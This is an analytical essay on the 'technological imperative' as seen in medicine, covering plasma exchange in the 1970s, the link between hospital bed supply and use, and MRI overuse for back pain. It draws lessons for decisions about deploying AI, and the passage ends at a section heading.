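# Capability availability as a driver of AI deployment: what medical technology shows about deploying without demonstrated need

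## What the technological imperative is, and how need differs from demand

The technological imperative is the claim that the existence of a technology creates pressure to use it, whatever the evidence of benefit. Economists, sociologists and ethicists have argued about it since the 1960s, mostly in relation to hospitals, where machines are expensive and doctors largely decide what patients receive. People now make a similar claim about artificial intelligence (AI). *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) describes AI entering healthcare, policing and finance with little democratic oversight, as if its arrival were inevitable and not a political choice. In both fields, the question is whether an organisation starts using a new tool because somebody needs what it does or simply because it is available.

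Hofmann (2015), in *Too much technology*, gives the example of a hospital that must have handheld ultrasound machines because its competitor has them. Nobody has counted the patients whom the old equipment served badly. The purchase may turn out well, but the hospital did not establish that beforehand, and staff will use the machines once they are on the ward. A capability is something a technology can do, whether or not anyone uses it, such as producing an image at the bedside. Deployment means putting that capability into regular use, inside an organisation or by release to others. The technological imperative is a claim about how people get from capability to deployment.

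### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase came into medicine through the American economist Victor Fuchs, who wanted to know why his country was spending so much more on health care. Fuchs (1968), in *The Growing Demand for Medical Care*, took the growth in spending between 1947 and 1967, about 8.0 per cent a year, and subtracted everything he could account for. Rising medical prices explained 3.7 points of it, population growth 1.6 and rising incomes 2.3. Medical care had also become dearer relative to other goods, which should have put people off slightly, so he took away 0.2. That left

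8.0 − (3.7 + 1.6 + 2.3 − 0.2) = 0.6

points a year with no explanation. For 1947 to 1957 the leftover was only 0.2 points, well within the possible error of his estimates. For 1957 to 1967 it was 1.0, and this was the part he thought needed explaining.

Patients seldom choose a blood test or a hospital stay for themselves, Fuchs argued. The doctor proposes it, so the supplier of care is also the buyer's chief adviser. Fuchs did not think that doctors exploited this for money. If they were the profiteers their worst critics took them for, he remarked, they would have raised prices far more. He thought that tradition and medical school taught them to give the best care technically possible, with the state of the art as the only limit they openly recognised, and he called this a "technologic imperative". Carmakers, by contrast, do not build the best car that engineering permits, because they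 would soon be out of business, and dentists often offer several treatments with their prices and let the patient choose. The only parallel he could think of for the doctor's control over demand was the military in total war, when a country has a single goal and stops weighing it against others.

The residual includes everything the analyst left out, so a habit of mind among doctors is only one possible explanation for it. Mechanic (1977), in *The Growth of Medical Technology and Bureaucracy*, took the idea of a technological imperative from Fuchs and defined it as the tendency to use any possible intervention, regardless of cost, if there is any possibility of gain. But Mechanic, a sociologist, also gave payment a large role. Insurers and governments had begun to pay the bills without controlling what doctors ordered, and technically minded doctors ordered more. Fuchs and Mechanic were both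 describing doctors who ignore the cost but expect some benefit to the patient. The phrase later took on a stronger meaning that covers using a technique with no good reason to expect any benefit.

People now use the phrase for three or more claims that are easily confused, including a prediction (what can be done will be done), a norm (what can be done ought to be done) and an excuse (we had no choice). Fuchs described a norm, which doctors often broke because a patient could not pay or a hospital lacked the staff. The prediction is false as a universal claim. Jennett (1985), in *High Technology Medicine*, mentions a proposal to install a hand-operated ventilator of 1876 at every mile along the Seine to revive the nearly drowned. The device existed, but the public expense prevented its installation.

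The prediction that a technology will be used has the most influence when it becomes an excuse for not trying to control it, and arguments over AI show how quickly that happens. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six hearings that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said he did not think the pause in AI development that some experts wanted would happen. Leach interprets these remarks as a belief in inevitability that spares legislators the hard work of legislating. She also points out that the industry witnesses who called AI unstoppable contradicted themselves by warning in the same hearings that heavy regulation would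 stop innovation.

Leach chose passages that illustrate her themes, so her method cannot show whether the senators would have written stricter laws had they believed otherwise. Blumenthal explained "inevitable" by comparing the situation to a gold rush with no rules and few law enforcers. He was describing people competing with nobody to stop them, and a senator is better placed than most to change that.

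### Whether the pressure excuses anyone

Bjørn Hofmann, a medical ethicist at the University of Oslo, reviewed the literature on the technological imperative in *Is There a Technological Imperative in Health Care?* (2002). He found many descriptions and explanations of it and judged that only some of them matter. The accounts he has discussed over the years fall roughly into three groups.

In one family of accounts, which Hofmann describes in *When means become ends*, technology controls us and cannot be unmade once it exists. Another family puts the pressure in institutions, where hospitals compete for patients and specialists, advanced equipment carries prestige, and available scanners get used. The remaining accounts concern the beliefs of doctors and patients, who assume that new is better than old, more is better than little, and knowing is better than not knowing. As a result, a doctor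 who orders no test seems not to care.

Hofmann was concerned in 2002 that people could conclude from any of these that technology reduces our responsibility for what we do. He argued that nobody can justify that conclusion. One way to test his argument is to trace a pressure back to its source. Suppose a doctor orders a scan that she thinks is pointless. The pressure on her is real, but it comes from a hospital that bought the scanner and set the routine. The hospital's managers can answer that they too were under pressure, from funding rules and public expectations, but those also come from people's decisions, in government and in society. People develop, produce, advertise, assess, adopt, use and withdraw medical technology, and Hofmann holds them responsible at every stage.

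He then argues that greater possibilities are no excuse, because they bring greater responsibility, in particular a moral duty to assess technologies properly. On this view there is no technological imperative, but technology does promote a moral imperative. A doctor with ten possible tests, for instance, has to answer for each one she orders or leaves out, while a doctor who can do nothing for a patient has little to answer for.

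Competition can put real pressure on every hospital to buy equipment without making the purchase inevitable. Suppose two hospitals would both rather keep their money than buy ultrasound machines. If only one buys, it draws patients and specialists away from the other. Each hospital therefore does better by buying, whatever the other does, and both end up with machines that neither wanted. Each would be close to the truth in saying it had no choice, but together they did have one, since an agreement or a regulator's rule would have let both keep the money.

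Some evidence suggests that governments can resist the technological imperative. Mechanic compared England, where the government set a fixed health budget in advance, with countries that paid whatever doctors and hospitals spent. Health professionals in England kept pressing for more, and costs still rose, but less than in many countries with open-ended budgets. Under the fixed budget, doctors rationed care through queues and their own judgement. Mechanic found little evidence that the result was fairer, since knowledgeable and demanding patients got more than their share.

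Hofmann seems right that responsibility doesn't disappear, but his argument leaves open how much each party bears. A doctor who fears a malpractice suit has less room to refuse than a hospital board, and the board has less than a health ministry. There is also a practical worry that when a dozen parties each carry a little responsibility, each can wait for the others to act. Hofmann's 2015 article partly addresses this by proposing that only technology with demonstrated benefit should enter routine practice, and that regulators should examine devices as critically as drugs. These proposals would put the burden on whoever approves routine use.

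### Need, demand, supply and use

Anyone who accepts a duty to assess a technology has to say what counts as needing it, and "need" is a loose word. Fuchs rejected it, complaining that in practice it could cover anything from a lifesaving operation to the removal of blackheads, and that patients and doctors perceive it differently. *Medical need and health need* adds a political objection: when need isn't clearly defined, well-resourced groups find it easier to have their claims accepted as needs, and poorer groups lose out. Both objections seem to me good reasons to define need tightly but poor reasons to give up the word, because without it we can't say that a popular service is doing no good.

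In health planning, *Development and importance of health needs assessment* (Wright, Williams and Wilkinson, 1998) defines need as the capacity to benefit. By this definition, a gravely ill person has no need for health care if no effective treatment exists. The definition extends to organisations and to technologies outside medicine if we add a comparator. Need is then the capacity of a person or organisation to benefit from an intervention, compared with the best available alternative, which may be doing nothing. A new tool that does a job no better than the old one meets no need, even if the job is important.

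Demand is what people ask for or will pay for, supply is what providers make available, and use is the care people actually receive. Fuchs warned against treating use as a measure of demand, because use depends on both demand and supply. By the same reasoning, a full appointment book is weak evidence of need.

*Need, demand, supply in health care*, by Rodriguez Santana, Mason and colleagues, uses invented patients to show that need and demand can each exist without the other. One patient has a cold caused by a virus and presses her doctor for antibiotics, which she gets. She has demand, supply and use but no need, because antibiotics do nothing for a virus. Another is growing forgetful and has dementia, but neither she nor her family knows it and no doctor has diagnosed it, so she has a need but no demand. A clinic that looked only at its prescriptions would count the first patient as a success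 and miss the second.

Since this definition of need requires an effective treatment, inventing one creates need. Rodriguez Santana and colleagues accept this: before the invention, the patient needed health, but there was no health care for her to need. So if use rises after a new technology arrives, need may have risen too, if the technology is effective.

Use can also rise for a less innocent reason. Hofmann points out that once doctors can measure or manipulate something, it tends to become a disease, and he gives high blood pressure and cholesterol as examples. Jennett, a Glasgow dean of medicine, recalled working for a physician who examined executives for insurance purposes. The physician so often found high blood pressure without symptoms, at a time when no simple treatment worked, that he never let anyone take his own blood pressure. The readings were accurate, but they were evidence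 of a real need only once good treatments existed, because until then nobody could benefit from them.

An availability effect occurs when greater supply of a technology increases its use while need stays the same. Wright and colleagues report something close to this in hospital admissions, which vary from place to place more with the supply of beds than with mortality indicators. Death rates are a crude measure of capacity to benefit, so the finding is only suggestive.

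Overuse is use where the expected harm or cost exceeds the expected benefit. A calculation by Hofmann shows how a technical improvement can lead to it. A test is right 80 per cent of the time, both for people with a disease and for people without it. If half the people tested are ill, 80 per cent of the positive results are correct. The test is then improved to 95 per cent and, because it is so good, doctors offer it to a healthier population in which 1 person in 100 is ill. Of 10,000 people, 100 are ill, and the test finds 95 of them. It also gives a false alarm to 5 per cent of the 9,900 healthy people, which is 495. Only 95 of the 590 positive results, or about 16 per cent, are correct, because doctors are now testing people who are much less likely to be ill.

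Underuse is failure to use something that would have brought a net benefit. It is harder to see than overuse because the people affected often never come in for care. Wright and colleagues note that many people with angina or multiple sclerosis are unknown to their general practitioner or to any hospital specialist, and that care tends to be least available where need is greatest. The same health system can have both problems. Rodriguez Santana and colleagues cite an estimate that wasteful spending takes up to 20 per cent of health expenditure in rich countries. The figure includes missed appointments and duplicated services as well as overuse, but the money could have gone to patients like the woman with undiagnosed dementia.

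Health technology assessment (HTA) is the structured review of a medical technology's benefits, harms and costs to inform a decision on adoption. The European definition quoted in *Ethical Evaluation in Health Technology Assessment* also includes social and ethical issues. According to Wright and colleagues, national HTA programmes grew out of a recognition that somebody should assess new services and treatments before they spread. HTA starts with a technology and evaluates it, whereas the needs assessment that Wright and colleagues recommend starts with the question "What is the problem?" Assessors consider possible solutions only after asking what services already exist and what patients want. In a need-based review of a proposed deployment, reviewers follow the same order, asking what problem exists, who would benefit, and whether something simpler would do.

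### Four questions to ask of any adoption

We should expect a new technology to be widely used if it is good, but also if people adopt technologies because they are available. Four questions help to tell these two explanations apart, both for hospital machines and for AI systems in offices.

1. Did use rise with availability while need stayed the same? Answering this takes some measure of need that does not itself depend on use. Without one, an availability effect looks exactly like a new treatment reaching people whom nobody could help before.

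2. Did organisations adopt the technology before they had evidence of benefit? Early adoption is sometimes reasonable, for instance when patients are dying and have no alternative. What matters then is whether anyone went on to collect the evidence, and whether a bad result would have changed anything.

3. Was the extra use worth little? A technology can be excellent on average and nearly worthless in the last tenth of cases to which people extend it. Fuchs made the same point in economists' terms: a decision should weigh the additional benefit against the additional cost, and for many medical procedures nobody knew how much better the newer one was.

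4. Would payment, rivalry or professional habit explain the pattern as well? These can be competitors to the technological imperative or the means by which it operates, and the difference matters for what to do about it. If doctors stop ordering a test as soon as the insurer stops paying for it, the fee was driving the use, and changing the fee will do more than another study of the test.

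## Plasma exchange in the 1970s: a treatment that became routine before it was tested

Therapeutic plasma exchange treats disease by replacing the liquid part of a patient's blood. It was rare in the early 1970s, but by the early 1980s doctors had tried it on about forty conditions, mostly before controlled trials could show which patients it helped. Barbara Koenig, an anthropologist and former paediatric intensive care nurse, tried to explain how that happened in *The Technological Imperative in Medical Practice* (1988). Her doctoral thesis draws on fieldwork in twelve treatment units, eight in the United States and four in Britain. She watched more than 200 treatments and interviewed 25 doctors, 20 patients, 13 nurses and technicians, and 13 employees of the firms that made the equipment.

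She came to the subject with a grievance. As a nurse, she had spent a night beside a new dialysis machine that filled a three-year-old's body with fluid and nearly killed the child. Staff could have done the same job by hand, more easily and more safely, but the doctors kept using the machine. The experience gave her a good question, but it also led her to half expect the answer she found.

### What the machine does, and why its benefit was hard to judge

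In plasma exchange, blood leaves the patient through a large needle and enters a machine, which adds a drug to stop it clotting. A centrifuge spins the blood to separate the cells from the plasma, the liquid that carries them. The machine discards the plasma, up to four litres per session, and returns the cells with a replacement fluid prepared from donated blood. A session takes two to four hours.

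The reasoning behind plasma exchange is clearest in myasthenia gravis, a disease in which the body makes an antibody that blocks signals from nerves to muscles. Patients become weak, and some can no longer swallow or breathe. The antibody circulates in the plasma, so removing plasma removes antibody. But this also removes useful proteins, and the body keeps making the antibody. Koenig uses the physician Lewis Thomas's term "half-way technology" for treatments like this, which manage a disease without treating its cause.

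Doctors had trouble telling whether plasma exchange was making patients better. They asked people with arthritis how stiff they felt in the morning, or timed how long someone with myasthenia could hold out an arm, and a hopeful patient may do better on both. Many patients were also taking strong drugs to suppress the immune system, which could have produced the same improvement. The large machine, yards of tubing and attendants adjusting the controls made doctors worry about a placebo effect too. A fair trial would have connected the control patients to the machine for a sham exchange and had doctors assess the results without knowing who had received the real treatment. That was a lot to organise for rare diseases. The treatment cost between $400 and $1,500 a session, and by 1985 reports had linked it to more than fifty deaths.

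### The machines were already there

Plasma exchange used cell separators, which were designed for other work. An IBM engineer whose son had leukaemia helped the US National Cancer Institute build one of the first in the early 1960s, to collect white cells and platelets for cancer patients. By 1974 hospitals around the world had about 100 separators, many of them in blood banks. White-cell transfusion turned out to add little to the benefit of antibiotics, and Koenig thinks it was more than a coincidence that plasma exchange took off just as this use of the machines was declining.

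Keith Peters, a kidney specialist at Hammersmith Hospital in London, had considered plasma exchange but dismissed it as too laborious. Then, over lunch, a colleague described what the hospital's new separator could do, and Peters saw that the procedure would be easy. He had in mind Goodpasture's syndrome, in which an antibody attacks the kidneys and lungs and often kills. The first patient did not improve. The second, in 1974, recovered kidney function, and a laboratory in California confirmed that the antibody level had fallen. The availability of a machine prompted the experiment, but the experiment also had a good scientific basis, which researchers had only recently worked out.

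Use grew quickly after that, though nobody was keeping count. The market research firm Scoville Associates estimated 5,000 procedures in the United States in 1977 and 40,000 in 1980. Koenig calls this a 500 per cent increase, but it is 700 per cent, equivalent to doubling every year. A technician at the Mayo Clinic remembered roughly the same rate of growth in his own unit. Two doctors in the field, Kenneth Shumak and Gail Rock, put the 1982 total at 80,000.

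These numbers are soft. For 1980 alone they range from 21,327, the total reported to the American Blood Commission, to as many as 80,000, an estimate by the investment firm Montgomery Securities. The commission's figure leaves out doctors who worked outside blood banking. Koenig trusts the private firms more, because they could pay for surveys and their customers wanted accurate figures, although a firm writing for investors may also like the look of a growing market. Even on the lowest figure for 1980, use had more than quadrupled since 1977. Federal officials were slow to notice. They first put the 1979 total in the hundreds and later found that it was at least 10,000. Congress received its own review, the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Safety, Efficacy, and Cost Effectiveness of Therapeutic Apheresis* (1983), only after most of this growth had happened. (Apheresis is the general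 name for taking one component out of the blood and returning the rest.)

Availability seems to have driven some of this growth, though the growth alone does not prove it, since a good new treatment for neglected diseases would also spread quickly. In many units, use rose until the unit ran out of machines, nurses' time or plasma, so supply set the level. Doctors also extended the treatment to new diseases, and to milder cases of the old ones, faster than anyone could collect evidence on them.

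### How an experiment became a duty

Koenig's explanation begins with the manufacturers. Companies lent machines and sent engineers and sales staff, some of them former nurses, who worked beside the doctors and even turned the dials during early treatments. They also carried news between hospitals whose doctors were not yet talking to each other. One salesman handed out a one-page list of conditions that doctors had treated with plasma exchange, whether or not it had helped. Firms paid for research meetings and published journals that looked like ordinary medical journals but skipped the lengthy review. Doctors told Koenig that they saw through all of this, but they still went to the meetings and wrote for the journals, one of them for "a considerable sum of money". She says she could not measure how much the companies' efforts added to the growth.

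The doctors mostly regarded plasma exchange as research. At many sessions a scientist stood by with a beaker to catch the first and most concentrated plasma. Being first to try the technique on a disease earned a doctor credit even if it later failed, while negative results were hard to publish. All the doctors believed in controlled trials, but a chance result in one early patient could have more influence on how quickly they proceeded. The first patient of the first American group to treat myasthenia gravis, a serious pianist, regained the strength to play. Later patients responded less well, but the team continued. At Hammersmith the first patient had not improved, and the team waited two years before trying again.

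Desperate patients also pushed for plasma exchange. After the *Ladies' Home Journal* ran a few paragraphs on its use for lupus, the doctor it named received hundreds of letters, some marked "urgent". A man with multiple sclerosis read a line about the treatment in a patients' newsletter, telephoned a specialist in a distant city and talked his way into treatment. The idea was easy to grasp, and patients, nurses and doctors all spoke of it as cleaning the blood. The medical teaching text StatPearls still describes it as a way to "cleanse" the blood.

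Hope then affected how doctors and patients judged the results. When a woman felt no better after her first exchange, Koenig heard a doctor tell her that patients did not respond until they had had at least four. Another patient, with multiple sclerosis, described "a complete metamorphosis", but the nurse who treated her had never noticed any result.

Koenig's thesis centres on what she calls routinisation, the process by which people come to experience a new technique as ordinary. She saw this process begin when one hospital tried a new type of machine. The doctor in charge was on hands and knees fitting parts together, the manufacturer's representative had taken off his jacket to help, and at the end there was blood on the bed and plasma on the floor. In the established units, a nurse ran the session alone, sometimes reading a newspaper, and the doctor came in to insert the needle or not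 at all.

Treatment had not become trouble-free in the meantime. Over two weeks in one unit, Koenig recorded difficulties in one treatment out of three, from blocked veins to failed transport. But the nurses dealt with them, and the doctors who decided whether to prescribe plasma exchange saw less and less of what could go wrong. I find this the most persuasive part of her account because it explains how a treatment can come to feel safe without becoming much safer.

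Each unit also developed rituals. In one, after connecting the patient, the doctor would throw a bag of waste saline across the room into the sink, since a good shot was supposed to bring a quick session. In another, the nurse sent for tea as the last bottle ran in. Procedures differed even between units with the same machine, yet each unit held firmly to its own. Koenig concludes that the repetition served more than technical requirements, because it gave staff and patients a feeling of certainty that the results did not yet justify. Newcomers learned their unit's way as simply how things are done.

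In the last step, doctors come to feel that it is wrong to withhold a treatment that feels standard. One doctor told Koenig that denying patients plasma exchange for the sake of a trial seemed like a "Buchenwald approach to medicine". She saw other doctors treat patients who did not qualify for the doctors' own trials. But doctors could resist the pressure. One whom she calls Dr Ward turned away a weeping woman who did not qualify, saying that "you have to be hard-nosed or science won't get done". On another day, Dr Ward gave in. This case fits well with Hofmann's argument that doctors remain responsible for what they do under pressure, though Koenig adds that refusing is a heavy burden without an institution's support.

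The evidence that routine produces a sense of duty is thinner than the evidence for the other steps. Koenig interviewed almost nobody who had decided against plasma exchange, so she cannot say how often this happens. Some of the sense of duty can also be explained more simply, because doctors who saw patients survive would feel obliged to use the treatment even without any ritual. One blood specialist recalled that his patients with thrombotic thrombocytopenic purpura (TTP), a clotting disorder, "all used to die", and that with the new treatment they had stopped dying. Routinisation explains more in diseases such as multiple sclerosis and rheumatoid arthritis, where the benefit was in doubt.

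Koenig argues that running a trial in several hospitals starts to make a treatment routine before the results are in, because researchers must install the machines, train the staff and write the procedures. This complicates any plan to solve the problem with more trials. It isn't a reason to skip them, but it does suggest agreeing beforehand on what result would end the treatment.

### England, where doctors earned no fee

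Payment is the obvious rival explanation. American insurers officially refused to pay for experimental treatment, but they paid for most early plasma exchange because their computers already had billing codes for similar procedures. Procedures that used machines were also well paid in American medicine.

English doctors in the National Health Service had no direct financial gain from each treatment, but Koenig found the same emphasis on research and the same drift into routine use in their units. One doctor split the purchase of a cell separator into ten orders to avoid the health service's check on capital spending. English patients rarely asked for plasma exchange, and most of those Koenig met had not heard of it before receiving it, because they reached specialists through a general practitioner and the press seldom named doctors. The treatment could therefore become routine without fees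 or patient demand.

The comparison cannot show whether fees made plasma exchange spread faster, because Koenig did not compare rates of use in the two countries. She accepts that money may change the pace. English doctors were also rewarded in other ways. One senior doctor told her that a junior colleague had built his career on early work in the treatment.

### What the evidence showed later

Enthusiasm cooled in the 1980s. Early successes were hard to repeat in controlled trials, and Shumak and Rock concluded in 1984 that it was still unclear when doctors should use plasma exchange. Trials in rheumatoid arthritis found some improvement, but nobody knew whether bed rest would have worked as well. Koenig noticed that reviewers had become much more cautious although the basic information had changed only slightly, so fashion may have influenced both the early enthusiasm and the later caution.

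Plasma exchange is still used for some diseases. *Guidelines on the Use of Therapeutic Apheresis in Clinical Practice* (Connelly-Smith, Alquist and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the evidence for the American Society for Apheresis and sorted the uses of plasma exchange into categories. These range from diseases for which it is an accepted first-line treatment, such as TTP, to diseases for which the evidence suggests that it does not work or does harm. Asthma and disseminated cancer, both on Koenig's list of conditions that doctors had tried treating with it, have not become standard uses. For many conditions, doctors are still unsure how often to give it and when to stop.

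Early adoption therefore did not show that the treatment was useless. If doctors had waited for finished trials, some arthritis patients would have avoided the needles and the risk, but some TTP patients who survived would have died. The same pressures led doctors to use plasma exchange for both kinds of disease, and every patient treated outside a trial was a lost chance to learn which diseases it helped. For this reason, the doctors who ran the blood banks, and so controlled many of the machines, often said that they wanted to treat patients only within trials. One of them told Koenig that every request in his hospital had to come through him, then added, "I don't usually refuse." Blood bank doctors knew that a colleague they turned down could buy his own separator, and in some hospitals this happened.

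## Scanners and surgical robots: what hospitals do once they own the machine

Hospitals began plasma exchange on cell separators they had bought for other work. The suspicion that supply drives use is older and began with hospital beds. Max Shain and Milton Roemer argued in 1959 that hospital costs depend on the supply of beds, and in 1961 Roemer described what happened after one hospital added many beds. Others turned his observation into the law that a built bed is a filled bed. Delamater, Messina and colleagues (2013) write in *Do More Hospital Beds Lead to Higher Hospitalization Rates?* that Roemer himself seemed somewhat surprised to see it become a law.

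A full ward doesn't by itself show that the beds were needed. When Congress asked its auditors at the General Accounting Office to check the law, GAO (1991) first contrasted two models. In one, providers study how much illness there is and build what they need to treat it. In the other, doctors adjust to the space they have. They admit only the seriously ill when beds are short, but when beds are plentiful they also admit people who would otherwise have stayed at home. Under both models, places with more beds have more patients.

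Availability has an effect of its own if, of two towns with the same amount of illness, the one with more hospital beds has more patients because of them. If planners build beds in a town because many elderly residents have weak hearts, and the beds fill, supply has merely followed need. Even when availability does raise admissions, the extra ones may be worthwhile. Van Doorslaer and Van Vliet (1989), in *A Built Bed Is a Filled Bed?*, point out that new beds may fill because people were already waiting for them, or because doctors, who know more than their patients, create the demand. *Unique patterns of healthcare utilization* mentions an Australian region where visits rose by 18 per cent after an emergency department opened, while the population grew by 3 per cent. Nobody can tell from those two numbers whether the extra visitors had been going without care or could have stayed at home.

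Estimates of the effect tend to shrink as the data improve. Van Doorslaer and Van Vliet reviewed 25 years of studies and expressed each result as an elasticity, the percentage rise in use that goes with a 1 per cent rise in beds. Studies that compared whole regions averaged 0.56 for admissions, so 10 per cent more beds went with 5.6 per cent more admissions. Studies of individual records, which could better allow for how ill each person was, averaged 0.20. In Van Doorslaer and Van Vliet's own data on 230,000 privately insured Dutch people, patients stayed longer where beds were plentiful, but hospitals did not admit more of them. Ginsburg and Koretz (1983), in *Bed availability and hospital utilization*, estimated that 10 per cent more beds would raise hospital use by about 4 per cent among patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans.

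GAO identified 29 American studies and calculated a correlation of 0.21 between capacity and use, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Other factors mattered much more, but even a weak effect was expensive because hospital spending was so large. GAO estimated that one fewer bed per thousand people would have cut admissions by over 4 per cent in 1983, a reduction worth about $5 billion.

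Delamater and colleagues controlled for need by using admissions for heart attacks, strokes and broken hips to measure how ill a population was, since doctors admit nearly everyone with these conditions however many beds they have. After adjusting for this and several other measures, they found that people in Michigan with more beds within reach still spent more days in hospital in 2010. The result held in 254 of the 268 ways they grouped the state's zip codes. They accept that comparing places cannot establish cause. Michigan also approves new beds according to forecast need, so some beds may be where they are because planners foresaw need that the model did not capture.

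Today a full ward may well reflect a shortage of beds. *Influence of bed occupancy and patient characteristics on bedspacing practices* reports that the number of hospital beds per person has been falling for decades in most OECD countries, and that many countries now have more patients than they can accommodate.

### Back pain and the MRI scanner

Hospital patients are admitted for so many reasons that need is hard to measure. It is easier to measure for low back pain, because doctors broadly agree about who needs a scan. More than 80 per cent of cases are nonspecific, a category that includes strains and worn discs, and most patients improve within weeks with or without treatment. Guidelines therefore advise doctors to wait four to six weeks before ordering magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), unless there is a warning sign of something serious. Barnett (2020) notes in *Observational Study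 of the Downstream Consequences of Inappropriate MRI* that doctors often order the scan earlier.

In *Magnetic Resonance Imaging And Low Back Pain Care For Medicare Patients* (2009), Jacqueline Baras and Laurence Baker of Stanford University studied whether the supply of scanners affects the care of Medicare patients with low back pain. Using Medicare claims from 1998 to 2005, they sorted the areas where patients lived into four groups by the number of MRI machines available. According to the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging, 17.2 per cent of patients in the areas with the most machines had a scan within a year, against 15.8 per cent in the areas with the fewest. MDedge's *MRI May Spur Unnecessary Interventions for Low Back Pain* reports that the study covered 832,000 episodes of treatment, and that patients in the best-supplied areas were 15 per cent more likely to have a scan in the first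 30 days and 10 per cent more likely within the year.

Back surgery was more common in areas with more MRI scanners. Baras and Baker projected that if every Medicare patient with new back pain in 2004 had lived in the areas with the fewest scanners, there would have been 12,277 fewer scans and 1,825 fewer back operations. *MRI abundance may lead to excess in back surgeries, study shows* (Medical Xpress, 2009) reports these as falls of 5.4 and 9 per cent. Earlier research had found that higher rates of surgery do not leave patients better off.

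The two projections imply totals of about 227,000 scans and 20,000 operations, or one operation for every eleven scans. The extra scans came with a higher rate of surgery, one extra operation for every seven. This is surprising, because patients who get a scan only because a machine is nearby ought to be milder cases than average, and so less likely to have surgery. Perhaps the areas with many scanners also had more surgeons, or surgeons more willing to operate. Or perhaps the extra scans went mostly to people who were already seeing a surgeon.

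Claims data cannot settle this, because bills do not record how much pain the patient was in. David Levin, a radiologist, raised another difficulty in Diagnostic Imaging's *Study finds back surgery, number of scanners linked*. Some insurers use radiology benefit managers, firms that restrict which scans the insurer will pay for. Where these firms are strong, doctors order fewer scans and hospitals have less reason to buy a machine, so the firms could explain both the fewer scans and the fewer machines. This objection is somewhat weaker because the patients in the study had traditional Medicare, not private insurance. If the firms discouraged purchases and Medicare patients had fewer scans as a result, that would be an availability effect.

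James Thrall of the American College of Radiology complained that the data were out of date, since Medicare imaging had grown by only 2 per cent in 2006 and 2007 and had shrunk in 2008. Baker replied that Medicare spent less in 2008 because it paid lower rates for imaging, not because doctors provided fewer services. They disagreed about how large the problem still was, which has no bearing on whether supply affected use in the years Baras and Baker studied.

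Shreibati and Baker used a stronger design in *The relationship between low back magnetic resonance imaging, surgery, and spending*. They identified orthopaedists and primary care doctors who began billing for MRI themselves instead of sending patients elsewhere. When a doctor gets a scanner is unrelated to how bad a particular patient's back is, so the purchase works rather like a lottery. Some patients get a scan they would not have had a year earlier, and researchers can follow what the extra scans lead to.

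Orthopaedists and primary care doctors both scanned more once they had the equipment. Having a scan raised the probability of surgery by 34 percentage points among the orthopaedists' patients but had no statistically significant effect among the primary care doctors' patients. A scan showing a worn disc seems to lead to surgery mainly when a surgeon is looking at it. The 34-point estimate is valid only if nothing else in the practice changed at the same time. An orthopaedist who buys a scanner may also be trying to do more surgery, in which case the estimate is too high.

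These doctors earned a fee for each scan, so they gained the machine and a financial reason to use it at the same time. Clemens and Gottlieb (2014) studied the effect of payment alone in *Do Physicians' Financial Incentives Affect Medical Treatment and Patient Health?* In 1997 Medicare merged 210 payment areas into 89, which raised some doctors' fees and lowered others' for reasons unrelated to their patients. Where fees rose by 2 per cent, doctors provided about 3 per cent more care, and the response was strongest for elective procedures such as cataract surgery. Clemens and Gottlieb found only modest evidence that fees influence which doctors buy scanners.

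### What follows an unnecessary scan

A scan can be very valuable for a patient whose back pain may come from a tumour. *Technology Regulation Reconsidered* (Horwitz, Nichols and colleagues, 2024) compares patients on either side of borders between states that do and don't regulate equipment purchases. It treats imaging as the classic example of a technology with clear value in specific uses but little or even negative value for the additional patients scanned as use expands. Hofmann's improved test lost its value in the same way once doctors offered it to healthier people.

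MRI often picks up abnormalities unrelated to the patient's pain. An abnormality probably explains the symptoms of a patient with warning signs, but in a patient with an ordinary strain, the same abnormality may have been there harmlessly for years. Once it is reported, someone has to decide what to do about it.

Until June 2006, doctors at a public back clinic in Denmark ordered MRI according to clinical signs, cost and whether a scanner was available. After that, every patient who met certain criteria had a scan before the clinical examination. The case for scanning everyone can sound reasonable. In *Routine versus needs-based MRI in patients with prolonged low back pain*, Jensen, Claus and Leboeuf-Yde (2010) explain that MRI has no known physical side effects and that detailed knowledge of the spine might improve treatment, though to their knowledge nobody had tested whether it did. The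 clinic changed its routine before comparing patients from before and after the change.

MRI may be physically harmless, but the care that follows it may not be. An incidental finding is a result that calls for action but is unrelated to the reason for the test, and a cascade is the care that follows from it. *Cascades of Care After Incidental Findings in a US National Survey* (Ganguli, Simpkin and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an odd electrocardiogram that leads to a stress test and then to a catheter in the heart, which reveals no disease. Each step is a sensible response to the one before. A doctor who has seen the anomaly can't easily ignore it, and she is now deciding about a patient with an abnormal result rather than one who seemed well.

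Ganguli and colleagues surveyed 376 American internists, and almost all had seen a cascade of follow-up care. Three quarters had seen one lead to an invasive test, and half to a hospital stay. Most had also seen one uncover something important, such as a cancer, but fruitless cascades were more common. About 31 per cent of the doctors saw a fruitless one at least once a month, while 15 per cent saw a useful one that often. A third said the original test in their latest case might not have been appropriate. Many had followed up because the finding seemed important, but 44 per cent were following local or professional norms and 31 per cent feared a lawsuit.

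Fewer than a third of these doctors said that a fruitless cascade had made them less likely to order the same test again. The survey relies on memory, and fewer than half of the eligible doctors replied, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

A study by UK Biobank, a large health research project, shows how hard it is to catch serious disease in healthy volunteers without raising false alarms. According to *A Just Standard*, radiologists read the scans of 1,000 people and reported incidental findings in 179, and follow-up led to a serious diagnosis in 21. The other 158 went through tests and worry without a serious diagnosis. The researchers also tried having radiographers, the staff who take the images, flag anything alarming for a radiologist. This method produced only 13 false alarms but missed 16 of the 21 serious diagnoses. Not every serious diagnosis helps the patient, because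 finding a tumour early is useful only if treating it then works better than treating it later.

Costs are similarly uneven. *Incidental findings on non-contrast abdominal computed tomography in an asymptomatic population* reports that follow-up care for 15 of the people scanned cost 44,988 Swiss francs, and one person with a liver lesion accounted for 35,208 of it. *Medicare Savings From Conservative Management of Low Back Pain* (2018) reports that patients who had an early MRI cost $2,500 more in the first year than patients whose doctors waited, and patients who had an early CT scan cost $19,900 more. The CT gap is so large that doctors were almost certainly sending sicker patients for CT, which may also explain part of the MRI gap.

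### Choosing Wisely, or overuse treated with advice

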